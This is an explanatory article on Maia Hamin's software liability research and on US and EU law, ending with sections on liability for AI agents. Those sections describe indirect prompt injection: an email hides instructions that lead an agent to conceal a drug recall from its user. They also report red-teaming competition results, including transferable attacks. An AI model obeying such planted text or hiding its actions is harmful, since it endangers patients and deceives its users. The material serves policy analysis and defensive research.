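# Maia Hamin on software liability, AI and cybersecurity policy

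## Who is Maia Hamin, and what is the software liability debate?

Maia Hamin is a cybersecurity policy researcher who has written on software liability, the use of AI in hacking and the testing of AI systems. Software liability is a software vendor's legal responsibility for harm caused by security flaws in its product. In most industries, a company that sells a faulty product can expect to pay for the damage, but software companies mostly have not had to. Since the early 2020s, both the United States and the European Union have considered changing that.

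Hamin studied computer science at Princeton, according to her staff profile, the Atlantic Council's *Maia Hamin*, and worked as a software engineer on the privacy and civil liberties team at Palantir, a data-analysis company. A TechCongress fellowship then took her to the office of Senator Ron Wyden, where she worked on legislation and oversight in cybersecurity, privacy and AI. She moved on to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, as an associate director with its Cyber Statecraft Initiative. From there she went on assignment to the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), at first on leave from the Council, as an earlier profile, DFRLab's *Maia Hamin*, explains. (DFRLab is the Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.) The Council now lists her as a former associate director. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards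 and Innovation, or CAISI, and her latest documented post is there: it is the affiliation beside her name in the March 2026 paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

One text in the table below, the essay *Three Questions on Software Liability* by Hamin, Herr and Scott (2023), appeared in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. It is about what a liability law would have to settle. Four months later, Hamin, Brackett and colleagues (2024) published *Design questions in the software liability debate*, a much longer survey of the literature. DFRLab also lists a report on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal body that studied major cybersecurity failures. In the same month, by DFRLab's dating, Hamin and Stewart Scott published a report on whether generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) can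 help hackers. At CAISI, Hamin turned to measurement, writing *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* with Edelman, a post that NIST (2025) published at the end of November 2025.

| Date | Text | Written with | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | *Who's Afraid of the SEC?* | no co-author | Atlantic Council |
| September 2023 | *Three Questions on Software Liability* | Trey Herr, Stewart Scott | Lawfare |
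| January 2024 | *Design questions in the software liability debate* | Sara Ann Brackett, Trey Herr, with Andy Kotz | Atlantic Council |
| February 2024 | *Hacking with AI* | Stewart Scott | Atlantic Council |
| February 2024 | *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* | Alphaeus Hanson, Trey Herr, Stewart Scott | Atlantic Council |
| November 2025 | *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* | Benjamin Edelman | NIST |
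| March 2026 | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | a large team led by the security company Gray Swan AI | preprint |

### Why vendors have rarely paid

For decades, scholars and litigators have discussed liability for insecure software. The lawyer Jim Dempsey calls it the "third rail" of cybersecurity policy, a subject politicians prefer to avoid (Dempsey, *Cybersecurity's Third Rail*).

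The most direct obstacle is the contract. Customers usually have to click to accept the vendor's terms when they install a program, and these "clickwrap" terms often disclaim what little liability the vendor would otherwise face. A large buyer might negotiate, but a small one that depends on a particular product has little choice. Law professors Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky observe that licence agreements today largely leave users to bear the loss. They note that a new law could bar such disclaimers, perhaps with an exception for sophisticated customers who want to bargain over risk (Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024), *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*).

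A flaw in a vendor's product may also be in code that someone else wrote. Commercial programs contain a great deal of open-source software, which anyone may use for free. Its developers license it "as is", with no promise that it is safe, so they have accepted no responsibility for the flaws a vendor ships with it.

Even without these barriers, a claimant would struggle to prove fault. No one knows how to write complex software without bugs, so a flaw does not show that anyone was careless. To argue that the vendor should have built the product differently, the claimant may need to show which other designs were available at the time and what they would have cost. Bambauer and Teplinsky warn that such cases are slow and expensive. The vendor can also argue that the customer contributed to the breach by configuring the program badly or failing to install an update.

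### One breach under different rules

The main legal terms are easier to tell apart in a single invented example. A hospital buys a file-transfer program and uses it to send patient records to insurers. The program's login page inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database query. An attacker types a database command in place of a user name and copies the records of 200,000 patients. This flaw is called SQL injection, after the language used to query databases. A standard defence is to send the visitor's text separately from the command, so that the database never treats the text as an instruction.

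Under *strict liability*, a vendor is responsible for harm its product causes, no matter how careful it was or how thoroughly it tested the product. The hospital would have to show that the program had the flaw and that the attacker got in through it.

Under *negligence*, the hospital would have to prove more, because the vendor is responsible only for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The court would compare the vendor's conduct with a *standard of care*, the level of care the law expects. Bambauer and Teplinsky suggest that this could be the diligence of a reasonably prudent designer, programmer or tester in similar circumstances. They compare it with medicine, where a doctor is not liable every time a patient fares badly. The hospital has a good case here, since the defence against SQL injection is well known. If the attacker had found an obscure flaw that a careful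 tester would also have missed, the hospital would probably lose, even though its patients would have suffered the same harm.

If that standard only requires vendors to act reasonably, it can apply to both a start-up and a cloud provider, but neither can be sure in advance what a court will demand. Some vendors will overspend on security and others will risk being held liable. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by listing the factors a judge should weigh, as US copyright law does for fair use. The legal scholars Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky would start from product liability law instead. Under their approach, as Bambauer and Teplinsky describe it, a court would ask whether the vendor could and should have chosen a different design, given the risks it could have known about. A vendor could therefore lose even if it had followed every industry standard.

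A *safe harbor* protects a vendor from liability if it followed defined practices. If the law requires code review and security testing, and the file-transfer company has records of both, the hospital's claim could fail even though the flaw was elementary. The claim would fail more easily if the law granted complete immunity than if it created only a presumption in the vendor's favour, which the hospital could rebut with evidence. Legislators would also have to decide whether vendors may certify their own compliance or need an outside certifier, which gives more assurance but costs more. Bambauer and Teplinsky also mention an "inverse safe harbor", under which certain very bad practices bring automatic liability. If those practices included building database queries out of raw user input, the hospital could establish liability by showing that the company had done so, with little need for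 an expert witness.

*Secure by design* is the engineering policy principle that vendors should build security into a product and not leave it to customers. For the hospital's program, the vendor would prevent SQL injection in the code so that the hospital does not have to buy a filter to catch malicious input. The principle would need to be more precise before a legislature could write it into a standard of care. Ghaffari-Tabrizi, Sherman and Rosenzweig were still discussing how to define and measure it in *Security by Design in Perspective* (2025), after two years of research on the subject for Lawfare.

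Under any of these rules, if the vendor had released a fix in March and the hospital had not installed it by June, a court would need some way to divide the loss between them.

### The 2023 strategy and the Cyber Resilience Act

In March 2023 the Biden administration took up the idea in its National Cybersecurity Strategy, promising to work with Congress and industry on "legislation establishing liability for software products and services" (quoted in Friedman, 2023, *Industry awaits details on software liability legislation under Biden national cyber strategy*). The administration wanted to place responsibility on companies that fail to take reasonable precautions, rather than on end users or open-source developers whose components end up in commercial products. It also planned a safe harbor for companies that develop and maintain their software securely. The safe harbor would draw on sources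 such as NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a set of recommended practices, and would change as those practices improve.

Under the plan, the hospital in the invented case could sue the file-transfer company but not the volunteers whose code the company had used, and the company could defend itself with evidence of its development practices. The strategy was not law, however, and could not create a right to sue. SecurityWeek reported at the time that the liability plan was likely to meet resistance from business and Republicans in Congress.

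The European Union chose to regulate software security through the Cyber Resilience Act, which it adopted in 2024 as Regulation 2024/2847. The Act was still a proposal when Hamin, Herr and Scott wrote their essay, and they thought open-source developers had good reason to be angry about it. The adopted version exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially and places lighter duties on the foundations that support open-source projects. The Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess a product's security risks and sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must give the authorities an early warning within 24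 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Those fines go to the state, so a European hospital in the same position would get nothing from them. A separate EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation. Teplinsky (2025), in *Dancing on the Third Rail*, classes it as a strict liability regime with a broad definition of "product". The definition includes software. But only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury or the destruction of personal data. A patient whose treatment went wrong because of the attack might have a claim against the vendor, but the hospital would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

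### Where the law stands in late 2026

The European rules take effect in stages. Under the Cyber Resilience Act as adopted, the reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and most of the other provisions apply from 11 December 2027. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The older rules therefore still govern most software in use today.

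The promised US legislation had not appeared when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. A month later, Dempsey tried to persuade the new administration that software liability suited its aims (Dempsey (2025), *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*). He first pointed out that the government was on course to spend $5 billion replacing Chinese-made equipment in American telephone networks. Yet the Chinese state-sponsored group Salt Typhoon had broken into those networks with no sign that it had used a back door in Chinese equipment. Dempsey blamed weak security at American carriers and in the Western products they bought.

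Dempsey's second argument was about public money, since the federal government buys a great deal of flawed software and then pays for the consequences. Under Biden, suppliers had to attest that they followed certain development practices. Dempsey thought this was too weak, because some of the promises were only to make "a good-faith effort". He wanted suppliers to vouch for the product itself, for instance that it had no default passwords and did not put user input into database queries. He thought the supplier should be liable if the product had a common weakness that an available technique would have eliminated.

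Dempsey answered the common complaint that liability would stifle innovation by saying that many vendors were not innovating in security at all. Fifteen types of software weakness had appeared on every annual list of the most dangerous from 2019 to 2023. Many come from older programming languages, chiefly C and C++, which require programmers to manage a computer's memory by hand and so make exploitable mistakes more likely. Google had added 1.5 million lines of Rust, a newer language that prevents such mistakes, to Android 13 and found no memory-safety flaws in them. Dempsey conceded that rewriting all old code was impractical. He would instead ask whether the vendor could have avoided a flaw by using any of several reasonably available alternatives, some of which work on existing C and C++ code.

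That test is clearer than a bare duty to act reasonably, and it would give the hospital in the invented case a strong claim. But the repeated list entries are weaker evidence than Dempsey claims, because they describe the whole industry and cannot show that a particular vendor ignored a practical remedy. His immediate proposals are also narrower than his title. He supports a general right for customers to sue, but he mostly asks the administration for tighter rules on federal purchasing and critical infrastructure, which it could begin without waiting for Congress.

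The administration did not take this course. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) that the administration reversed a Biden-era initiative to impose stricter security requirements on federal software suppliers. Dempsey had also criticized Biden's approach, but he wanted something stronger. On 6 March 2026 the White House released its own cyber strategy. All six parts mirror earlier government policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), but Davis Wright Tremaine sees regulation as one of the clearest breaks with the 2023 strategy. The new strategy promises to cut compliance burdens and, in a phrase that CPO Magazine quotes, to "address liability". The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the document contains no legal or operational details, so the phrase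 is vague, but it seems more likely to mean relief from lawsuits because the passage is about easing burdens on companies. Market analysts at GovWin IQ also see the administration moving in nearly the opposite direction from Biden's mandatory rules and vendor liability.

Two bills before Congress show that the debate remains unsettled. In November 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, criticized a Senate proposal on telecommunications security that it says would limit the liability of major technology firms and the power of states to act against them. In EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, its director, Alan Butler, argues that the timing is especially bad because AI systems are now finding vulnerabilities at an alarming rate. With the other bill, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat,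 want to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, Graham (2026) reported in October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. AI agents are AI models that use tools over many steps to carry out a task.

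## What must a software liability law settle?

The White House had only outlined its proposal for vendor liability when Hamin, Herr and Scott published *Three Questions on Software Liability* in September 2023. They wanted to improve the proposal, and offered their questions as "a whetstone for liability advocates". They asked how much security is enough, what liability should cover and who should bear it, and why existing penalties have failed.

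### How much security is enough?

If software is less secure than it should be, Hamin, Herr and Scott see three possible explanations. Vendors may spend too little on security because they have no incentive to spend more. They may spend enough, but on the wrong things. Or the level of security that policymakers want may cost more than it is worth. Liability is an obvious remedy for underspending. It would help less with misdirected spending unless someone knows which measures work, and it would do harm if the target is too high. The authors say no one knows which mix of these explanations is true.

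It is unclear whether security is getting worse. Journalists report more incidents each year, but there are also more computers, users and lines of code, so the rate may be stable or falling. Some think rare catastrophes matter most and are becoming more dangerous as critical services come to depend on software. When the paper was written, Congress had only just created reporting requirements for critical infrastructure, and no robust public system covered the rest of industry. Attacks that good security prevented are even harder to count.

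Without such figures it is difficult to set a penalty, because the sum that compensates a victim may differ from the sum that makes a vendor change. Suppose that the file-transfer company in the hospital example has a 10% chance of a serious breach each year. A safeguard costing $3 million a year would cut the chance to 4%. If courts make the company pay $40 million per breach, the safeguard lowers its expected liability from $4 million a year to $1.6 million. That saves $2.4 million, less than the safeguard costs, so a company that looks only at the money will go without it. The safeguard pays for itself only when:

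payment per breach > cost of safeguard ÷ fall in the chance of a breach

Here the payment would have to exceed $50 million ($3 million ÷ 0.06). If only half of all breaches led to a payment, perhaps because some victims could not afford to sue, each payment would have to exceed $100 million.

Whether $40 million is too low depends on the harm. If $40 million covers all of it, the company's choice is sensible, and Hamin, Herr and Scott accept that a vendor should not change its behaviour in that case. But suppose patients suffer another $30 million of harm because their records are permanently available on the dark web, and courts do not know how to price that harm. The safeguard would then prevent $4.2 million of harm a year for $3 million, and the company would still not buy it.

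In *Standards for Software Liability* (January 2024), Dempsey puts the problem as "How buggy is too buggy?" He proposes a floor, a list of flaws that no product should contain, much as a building code rules out certain kinds of construction. Setting this floor does not require finding the ideal level of security. Livesay (2024), in *Stanford's Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards to establish software liability protections*, reported that regulators would draw on flaws that attackers commonly exploit. One source would be the catalogue of common software weaknesses that the MITRE Corporation keeps under a government contract.

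Above the floor, vendors would have a safe harbor. In *On Software Liabilities*, Schneier (2024) sorts software flaws under Dempsey's scheme into easy ones that the vendor should have fixed, obscure ones that no one could reasonably expect it to find, and those in the middle, which courts would have to judge. The SQL injection flaw in the hospital's program is an easy one, so the vendor would have to pay for it even with perfect records of code review and testing.

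A legislature could adopt the floor without waiting for better data, because a fixed administrator password is inadequate whatever the ideal level of security is. The safe harbor is harder to define, because someone must still decide which practices are worth their cost. Lipner (2024) thinks lawsuits are the wrong way to improve software security and would rather make vendors' development processes more transparent.

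The floor also doesn't limit what a vendor might owe after a single mistake. *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (Musser 2025) gives three reasons why that sum could be ruinous. Every customer runs the same code, so one flaw can hit all of them at once. The losses then spread to people who never bought the program, as they did in 2024 when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights. And a few companies dominate many software markets. Four companies hold more than half the market for programs that protect individual devices from attack, and CrowdStrike alone has 20%. If liability bankrupted CrowdStrike, its customers would be easier to attack.

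A law that caps damages must settle whether the cap applies to each lawsuit separately or to all of them together. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to devise a national cyber strategy, proposed a cap of 15% of the vendor's annual revenue. Musser points out that with a separate cap for each lawsuit, a vendor with 425 large corporate customers could owe 425 × 15%, or 6,375% of its annual revenue. With a single cap for all the lawsuits, the first few customers to win could take the full amount.

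Musser suggests letting the vendor convert the lawsuits into one compulsory class action, in which a court would divide a fixed share of the vendor's profits among everyone harmed. Large customers could not opt out and collect first. This would keep the vendor in business, but it could weaken the incentive to buy safeguards. For the file-transfer company, a fixed share of $20 million would be far below the $50 million that makes the safeguard worth buying.

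### Liability for what, and whose?

Software liability could mean responsibility for any harm that software causes, including harm from AI. Hamin, Herr and Scott interpret the 2023 strategy more narrowly, as referring to harm from security vulnerabilities. A law must still settle whether responsibility falls on the company that created the software or the organization that operates it. The strategy favoured holding the creator responsible, but operators choose settings and install updates, and no creator can guarantee that they will do this well.

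Even a vendor that accepts responsibility may not know how much harm a flaw in its software could cause. The same operating system can run a home office printer and a hospital's health records, and the harm from a flaw depends mostly on what the software connects to. Hamin, Herr and Scott doubt that a vendor can foresee every use of its product, and ask how a safe harbor could set one standard for all those uses.

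A law could impose stricter duties only on software built for dangerous uses, such as medical devices. But hospitals also run ordinary email programs, whose makers may not know that hospitals use them. Dempsey meant *Standards for Software Liability* partly to answer the criticism that security depends on context. The minimum standard he proposes would apply in every context, but it leaves open how much more a hospital should be able to expect.

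Under the product liability test that Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky favour, a court considers the risks a vendor could have known about, so it has some room to treat the hospital and the home office differently. A company that advertises its program to hospitals can hardly say it did not expect the program to handle patient records. According to the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023), Sharma and Zipursky also argue in their article that product liability gives vendors better incentives than negligence and helps narrow the gap in knowledge between industry and the courts.

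Sharma and Zipursky also want Congress to relax the *economic loss rule*, which in many states stops people from suing when someone else's carelessness has only cost them money. Courts have allowed claims where faulty software made a heart monitor burn a patient or a truck stall in an intersection. But a hospital that pays to restore its records has usually lost only money, so the rule could block its suit.

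*Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser 2025), a law review article, makes the most detailed objection to the product approach. It argues that most flaws are cheap to fix once found, so a better design was nearly always possible. The parties therefore really dispute how hard the vendor should have looked, which is a question about its conduct, as in negligence. This is convincing for ordinary coding errors, but less so for deliberate choices, such as a fixed password or an unsafe programming language, where the vendor knew the alternative and rejected it. Musser allows for exceptions, including a flaw in Intel processors whose fix slowed them by up to 50%.

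Musser also disputes the focus on security. In 2017, Russian-sponsored hackers spread the NotPetya malware through accounting software from the Ukrainian company Linkos Group. That attack and CrowdStrike's update each caused losses of about $10 billion. Linkos almost certainly could not have stopped such an attacker, while CrowdStrike seems to have released its update without proper testing. Yet under nearly all current proposals, Linkos could be liable and CrowdStrike could not, because CrowdStrike's failure involved no hacker.

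The distinction could also distort a vendor's decisions. The Solarium Commission's proposal would have given vendors 90 days to fix a vulnerability they knew about. A vendor close to the deadline would have reason to rush out an untested fix, since it would be liable for the vulnerability but not for crashes that the fix caused.

Musser would treat software development more like medicine or law, where professionals owe a duty of care mainly to their own clients. The hospital could sue the file-transfer company, but its patients could not. Open-source developers would not be liable because they sell nothing. Musser argues that lawsuits by hacked companies would still deter vendors, because a breach costs the hacked company far more than it costs any one consumer. But the company's loss should be compared with the combined loss of all the patients. Musser cites an average cost to business of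 $4.88 million per breach, or $24.40 for each of the 200,000 patients in the invented case. If the patients lost more than that on average, most of the harm would fall on people who could not sue the vendor.

### Why have existing penalties failed?

Buyers can see what a program does but not how secure it is, which makes it hard for them to force vendors to improve by choosing safer products. The source code is often secret, expert analysis is expensive, and the vendor may know little about components it took from others. Customers who discover a problem may find it too costly to switch. In *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software*, Biczók, Romanosky and Liu (2025) regard the resulting imbalance, in which consumers bear most of the harm and developers very little, as the most important cause of poor software.

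Hamin, Herr and Scott think that needs and threats vary too much, and change too fast, for a security label to cover them in one readable format, though a label might help. An advantage of liability is that buyers don't have to assess the risk themselves.

Companies already face some liability for breaches. All 50 states require them to report breaches in some form, and customers, investors and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take them to court. Hamin, Herr and Scott ask why this has not been enough, and use T-Mobile as their example. After a 2021 breach affected 76.6 million customers, the company settled a class action for $350 million and agreed to spend another $150 million on security. That averages $4.57 per affected customer in settlement money and $1.96 in security spending, or $6.53 in total, though these averages don't show what any customer received. By mid-2023, T-Mobile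 had suffered two more breaches, one of which exposed information on 37 million accounts.

The authors do not claim to know what went wrong. The security money may have been too little or badly spent, or T-Mobile may have had deeper problems. They also ask whether the company could simply ignore a payment of less than half a percent of its annual revenue. That percentage cannot settle the matter, which depends, as in the file-transfer example, on what the next safeguard would have cost and how much it would have reduced the risk. The authors also do not say when T-Mobile had to spend the $150 million, so the later breaches may have come before most of the work was done.

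The T-Mobile case is also an imperfect guide to vendor liability, because the company paid for failing to protect data it held as an operator. Hamin, Herr and Scott note that contracts probably protect vendors even better. Even basic liability could be a large change for vendors. The case is therefore a better reason to study how penalties work than to expect vendor liability to fail.

### What 123 articles recommend

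*Design questions in the software liability debate* examines how earlier writers handled these choices. Hamin, Brackett and colleagues collected 171 texts through keyword searches and an expert group's reading list, then removed those that were off topic or that they could not obtain. Two people read the remaining 123, which date from 1967 to 2023, and recorded whether each endorsed, criticized or only mentioned a given policy.

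| Subject | Articles that discuss it | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | 97 | More supporters and more critics than negligence has |
| Negligence | 95 | Of 86 articles that discuss both approaches, 7 endorse both |
| Which harms count | 89 | Most that address the point would include financial and physical harm |
| Secure development standards | 47 | 34 endorse them |
| Federal enforcement | 43 | 2 criticize it |
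| The customer's own conduct, such as installing updates | 40 | 9 would take it into account, 2 object |
| Separate rules for high-risk sectors | 31 | Just under half endorse them |
| Liability for open-source developers | 9 | None endorse it |

Writers have argued throughout the period over whether to use product liability or negligence, and neither side has come to dominate. Few have considered what to do when a customer fails to install an update. One proposal is to make vendors pay their customers' costs of applying fixes.

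The authors warn that the sample is not representative and that coding the articles involved judgement. Some of the counts are also easy to read too much into. Musser cites the survey as evidence of a near-consensus against holding open-source developers liable for careless mistakes, but 114 of the 123 articles do not discuss the question.

Hamin, Brackett and colleagues also recorded what each writer wanted liability to achieve. Compensating victims was an explicit goal in 56 articles and improving security in 41, and 25 articles had both goals. Writers who wanted compensation were more likely to favour strict product liability, while those who wanted better security leaned towards explicit development standards and government enforcement. The goals can conflict. For example, a safe harbor rewards vendors for good practice but leaves the victims of a compliant vendor without compensation.

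### Do courts need the missing data?

Hamin, Herr and Scott think that designing a law to improve security requires knowing which practices lead to better results. A judge deciding a single case can often do so knowing less. The hospital's claim depends on one well-known flaw, not on whether breaches are rising nationally. Schneier makes a similar point about car accidents and food poisoning. Courts divide responsibility for accidents among drivers, manufacturers and road conditions, and restaurants are liable for some food poisoning even though no kitchen can prevent all of it.

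The FTC's record also suggests that standards can develop case by case. Hamin and Isabella Wright reviewed 47 of its cybersecurity cases, and Musser reads their findings as evidence that the agency has insisted on consistent but adaptable minimum practices. However, these practices were mostly for companies that held data, and the agency's authority in this area remains in doubt.

Broader data become more useful when the flaw is less obvious or several parties share the blame. *Software Liability and Insurance* (Woods, 2024) proposes using insurers' records. Woods, who also works for the cyber insurer Coalition, gives the example of a remote-access program whose users are three times as likely as other companies to make a claim. The program may not explain the whole difference, because companies that choose it may differ in other ways, such as how well they manage their networks. Woods therefore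 calls it naive to assume that two of every three incidents among users would not have happened without the program, and to make its vendor pay two-thirds of the cost. But an insurer can at least compare users with non-users, which the victims in a class action can't do because they all used the same product.

Ace American Insurance brought one of the few cases in which an insurer has pursued a software vendor. It sued Accellion, which makes file-transfer software, for about $2.4 million after a ransomware attack on a customer, alleging that Accellion had failed to warn the customer about vulnerabilities. Accellion replied that its contract limited its liability to the fees the customer had paid, about $42,000. The two sides settled without any payment. Woods points to the contract terms and the difficulty of proving negligence, which were bigger obstacles than a lack of statistics. A new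 law could override such contract terms, and a floor like Dempsey's would make negligence easier to prove. Neither would require a national database of incidents.

Legislators who want penalties large enough to change behaviour have a harder task than judges. The $50 million threshold in the file-transfer example was easy to calculate only because the example gave the safeguard's effect on the chance of a breach. For most real safeguards, no one has a reliable figure for that effect.

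## Do the same duties fit AI systems?

In their Lawfare essay, Hamin and colleagues give two examples of liability for AI, a proposed EU directive and American lawsuits over recommendation algorithms, then narrow the subject to security flaws. Applying their three questions to AI is therefore an inference from the essay, not a position Hamin takes there. The EU proposal appears to be the AI Liability Directive. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*, the European Commission later dropped that directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision.

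### An attack or a mistake?

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example lets an AI agent sort its pharmacy's email. A drug company writes to recall a contaminated medicine, but the agent marks the message as read and leaves it out of the morning summary. The pharmacy keeps handing out the medicine, which harms a patient. The agent may have followed instructions in an email from an attacker, or it may have misjudged the recall notice on its own.

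The patient's injury is the same either way, but some liability rules apply only if there was an attack.

| Rule | An attacker misled the agent | The agent made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for security flaws, as in the 2023 US strategy | Applies, if the law treats the agent's weakness as a security flaw | Does not apply |
| Safe harbor for secure development | Could protect the vendor | Irrelevant, as there is no security claim |
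| Negligence | Applies if the vendor failed to take reasonable care | Applies on the same terms |
| US product liability | Applies if a court accepts that the agent is a product and finds it defective | Applies on the same terms |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers the patient's injury if the agent was defective | Applies on the same terms |

According to the legal blog Drug & Device Law (2025), a company could be strictly liable under the EU directive for failing to fix a flaw if an attacker exploits it and someone is hurt.

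A law that covered only security flaws would leave a bigger gap for AI than for ordinary software. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that cybersecurity incidents are almost always intentional, while AI can also cause harm by accident.

### How an attacker takes over an agent

In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. The attacker might need only an email address to hijack the pharmacy's agent. The attacker sends an email that looks like an advertisement but contains a passage telling the agent to mark the recall notice as read and not mention it. The agent receives the pharmacist's request and the mailbox contents as text, and must work out which text to obey. If it obeys the advertisement, the pharmacist sees an ordinary summary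 and has no reason to look further.

SQL injection also depends on confusing data with commands, but it has a standard defence. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two, so it is much harder to apply Dempsey's test of whether an available technique would have eliminated the weakness.

### What the red-teaming competition found

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a three-week public red-teaming competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Hamin is one of three CAISI staff among the paper's many authors. CAISI advised on the scoring, scenarios and analysis, and published its own unsigned summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

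The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one, much like the pharmacy's, a fake marketing email told the agent to hide a message about a deadline. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't mention it in its reply to the user.

Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts, and at least once against every model. They succeeded in about 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, attackers succeeded in all 37 against Gemini and in 13 against Opus.

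More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

They also took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against one model and replayed them against the others. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, succeeded with small changes in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who finds a way past the strongest model may therefore be able to use it against many others.

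The conditions favoured the attackers. They could read the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their extra filters. The paper therefore treats its rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single chance to succeed, not as an estimate of how often real attacks work.

### How much resistance is enough?

Hamin, Herr and Scott accept that all code has some exploitable flaws and do not expect liability to eliminate them. AI would need the same allowance, since a rule requiring perfect resistance would have made all 13 models defective. A law could instead compare a product with the best available alternative.

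The contrast is even sharper among newer models. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from a benchmark by Gray Swan, which also ran the competition. Attackers given 15 attempts beat Anthropic's Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, Muse Spark in 16.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 43.9%. Schneier concluded that preventing these attacks is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific ones.

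A legal standard based on such figures would have to state the number of attempts. If each attempt were independent and succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so the formula predicts about 38% for 15 attempts. The benchmark's figure for 15 attempts was 20.0%, probably because some scenarios are hard to break however often an attacker tries. A vendor could quote either 3.1% or 20.0% for the same model, and a real attacker can send far more than 15 emails.

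The choice of test can change which model looks safest. In August, OpenAI published its own results for hidden instructions, which put the three versions of GPT-5.6 in the opposite order, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

| Version of GPT-5.6 | Attack success on Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | Average attack success in OpenAI's tests |
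|---|---|---|
| Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, but the reversed order would matter to a court deciding whether a vendor should have used a different version. Tests also go out of date. Dziemian and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt can easily get past defences that once scored perfectly. Gray Swan has therefore repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The same warning applies to Anthropic's report that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder covered in *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

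The law could also apply to the whole agent, not just the model inside it. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and stop outside text from steering its actions. The pharmacy's agent, for example, could lack permission to mark messages as read, and its software could list every unread message, including any the model left out of its summary.

James Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a more general design, a safeguard for groups of agents, and recorded no successful attacks on one benchmark, according to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026). On another benchmark, the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than they did with safeguards on each agent separately. A court could weigh such a loss in performance against the harm the safeguard prevents, which is easier than deciding how obedient a language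 model should be.

### Secure by design for AI

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote in a request for public comment that "AI is software and therefore should adhere to secure by design principles." The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, agreed in its *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024). It argued that developers should take responsibility for weaknesses specific to AI rather than pass the cost on to customers.

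The institute's most ambitious idea comes from a 2023 paper by its president, Max Tegmark, and Steve Omohundro. Every program would carry a mathematical proof that it meets a precise specification, and hardware would not run a program without one. To prevent SQL injection, the specification only needs to require that a visitor's text never run as a command. A specification for the pharmacy's agent is harder to write, because the agent must not hide an important email and nobody has a formal definition of "important". The institute says the necessary specifications are not yet standardized. For now, proofs seem more useful for enforcing narrow limits, such as which actions an agent may take, than for checking its judgement.

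The institute also wants independent audits, including red-teaming, before dangerous systems receive a licence. It proposes strict liability for developers when advanced AI causes or facilitates harm, including when someone uses it for a cyberattack. This would cover much more than security flaws, because the developer could be liable even if the model did exactly what its user wanted.

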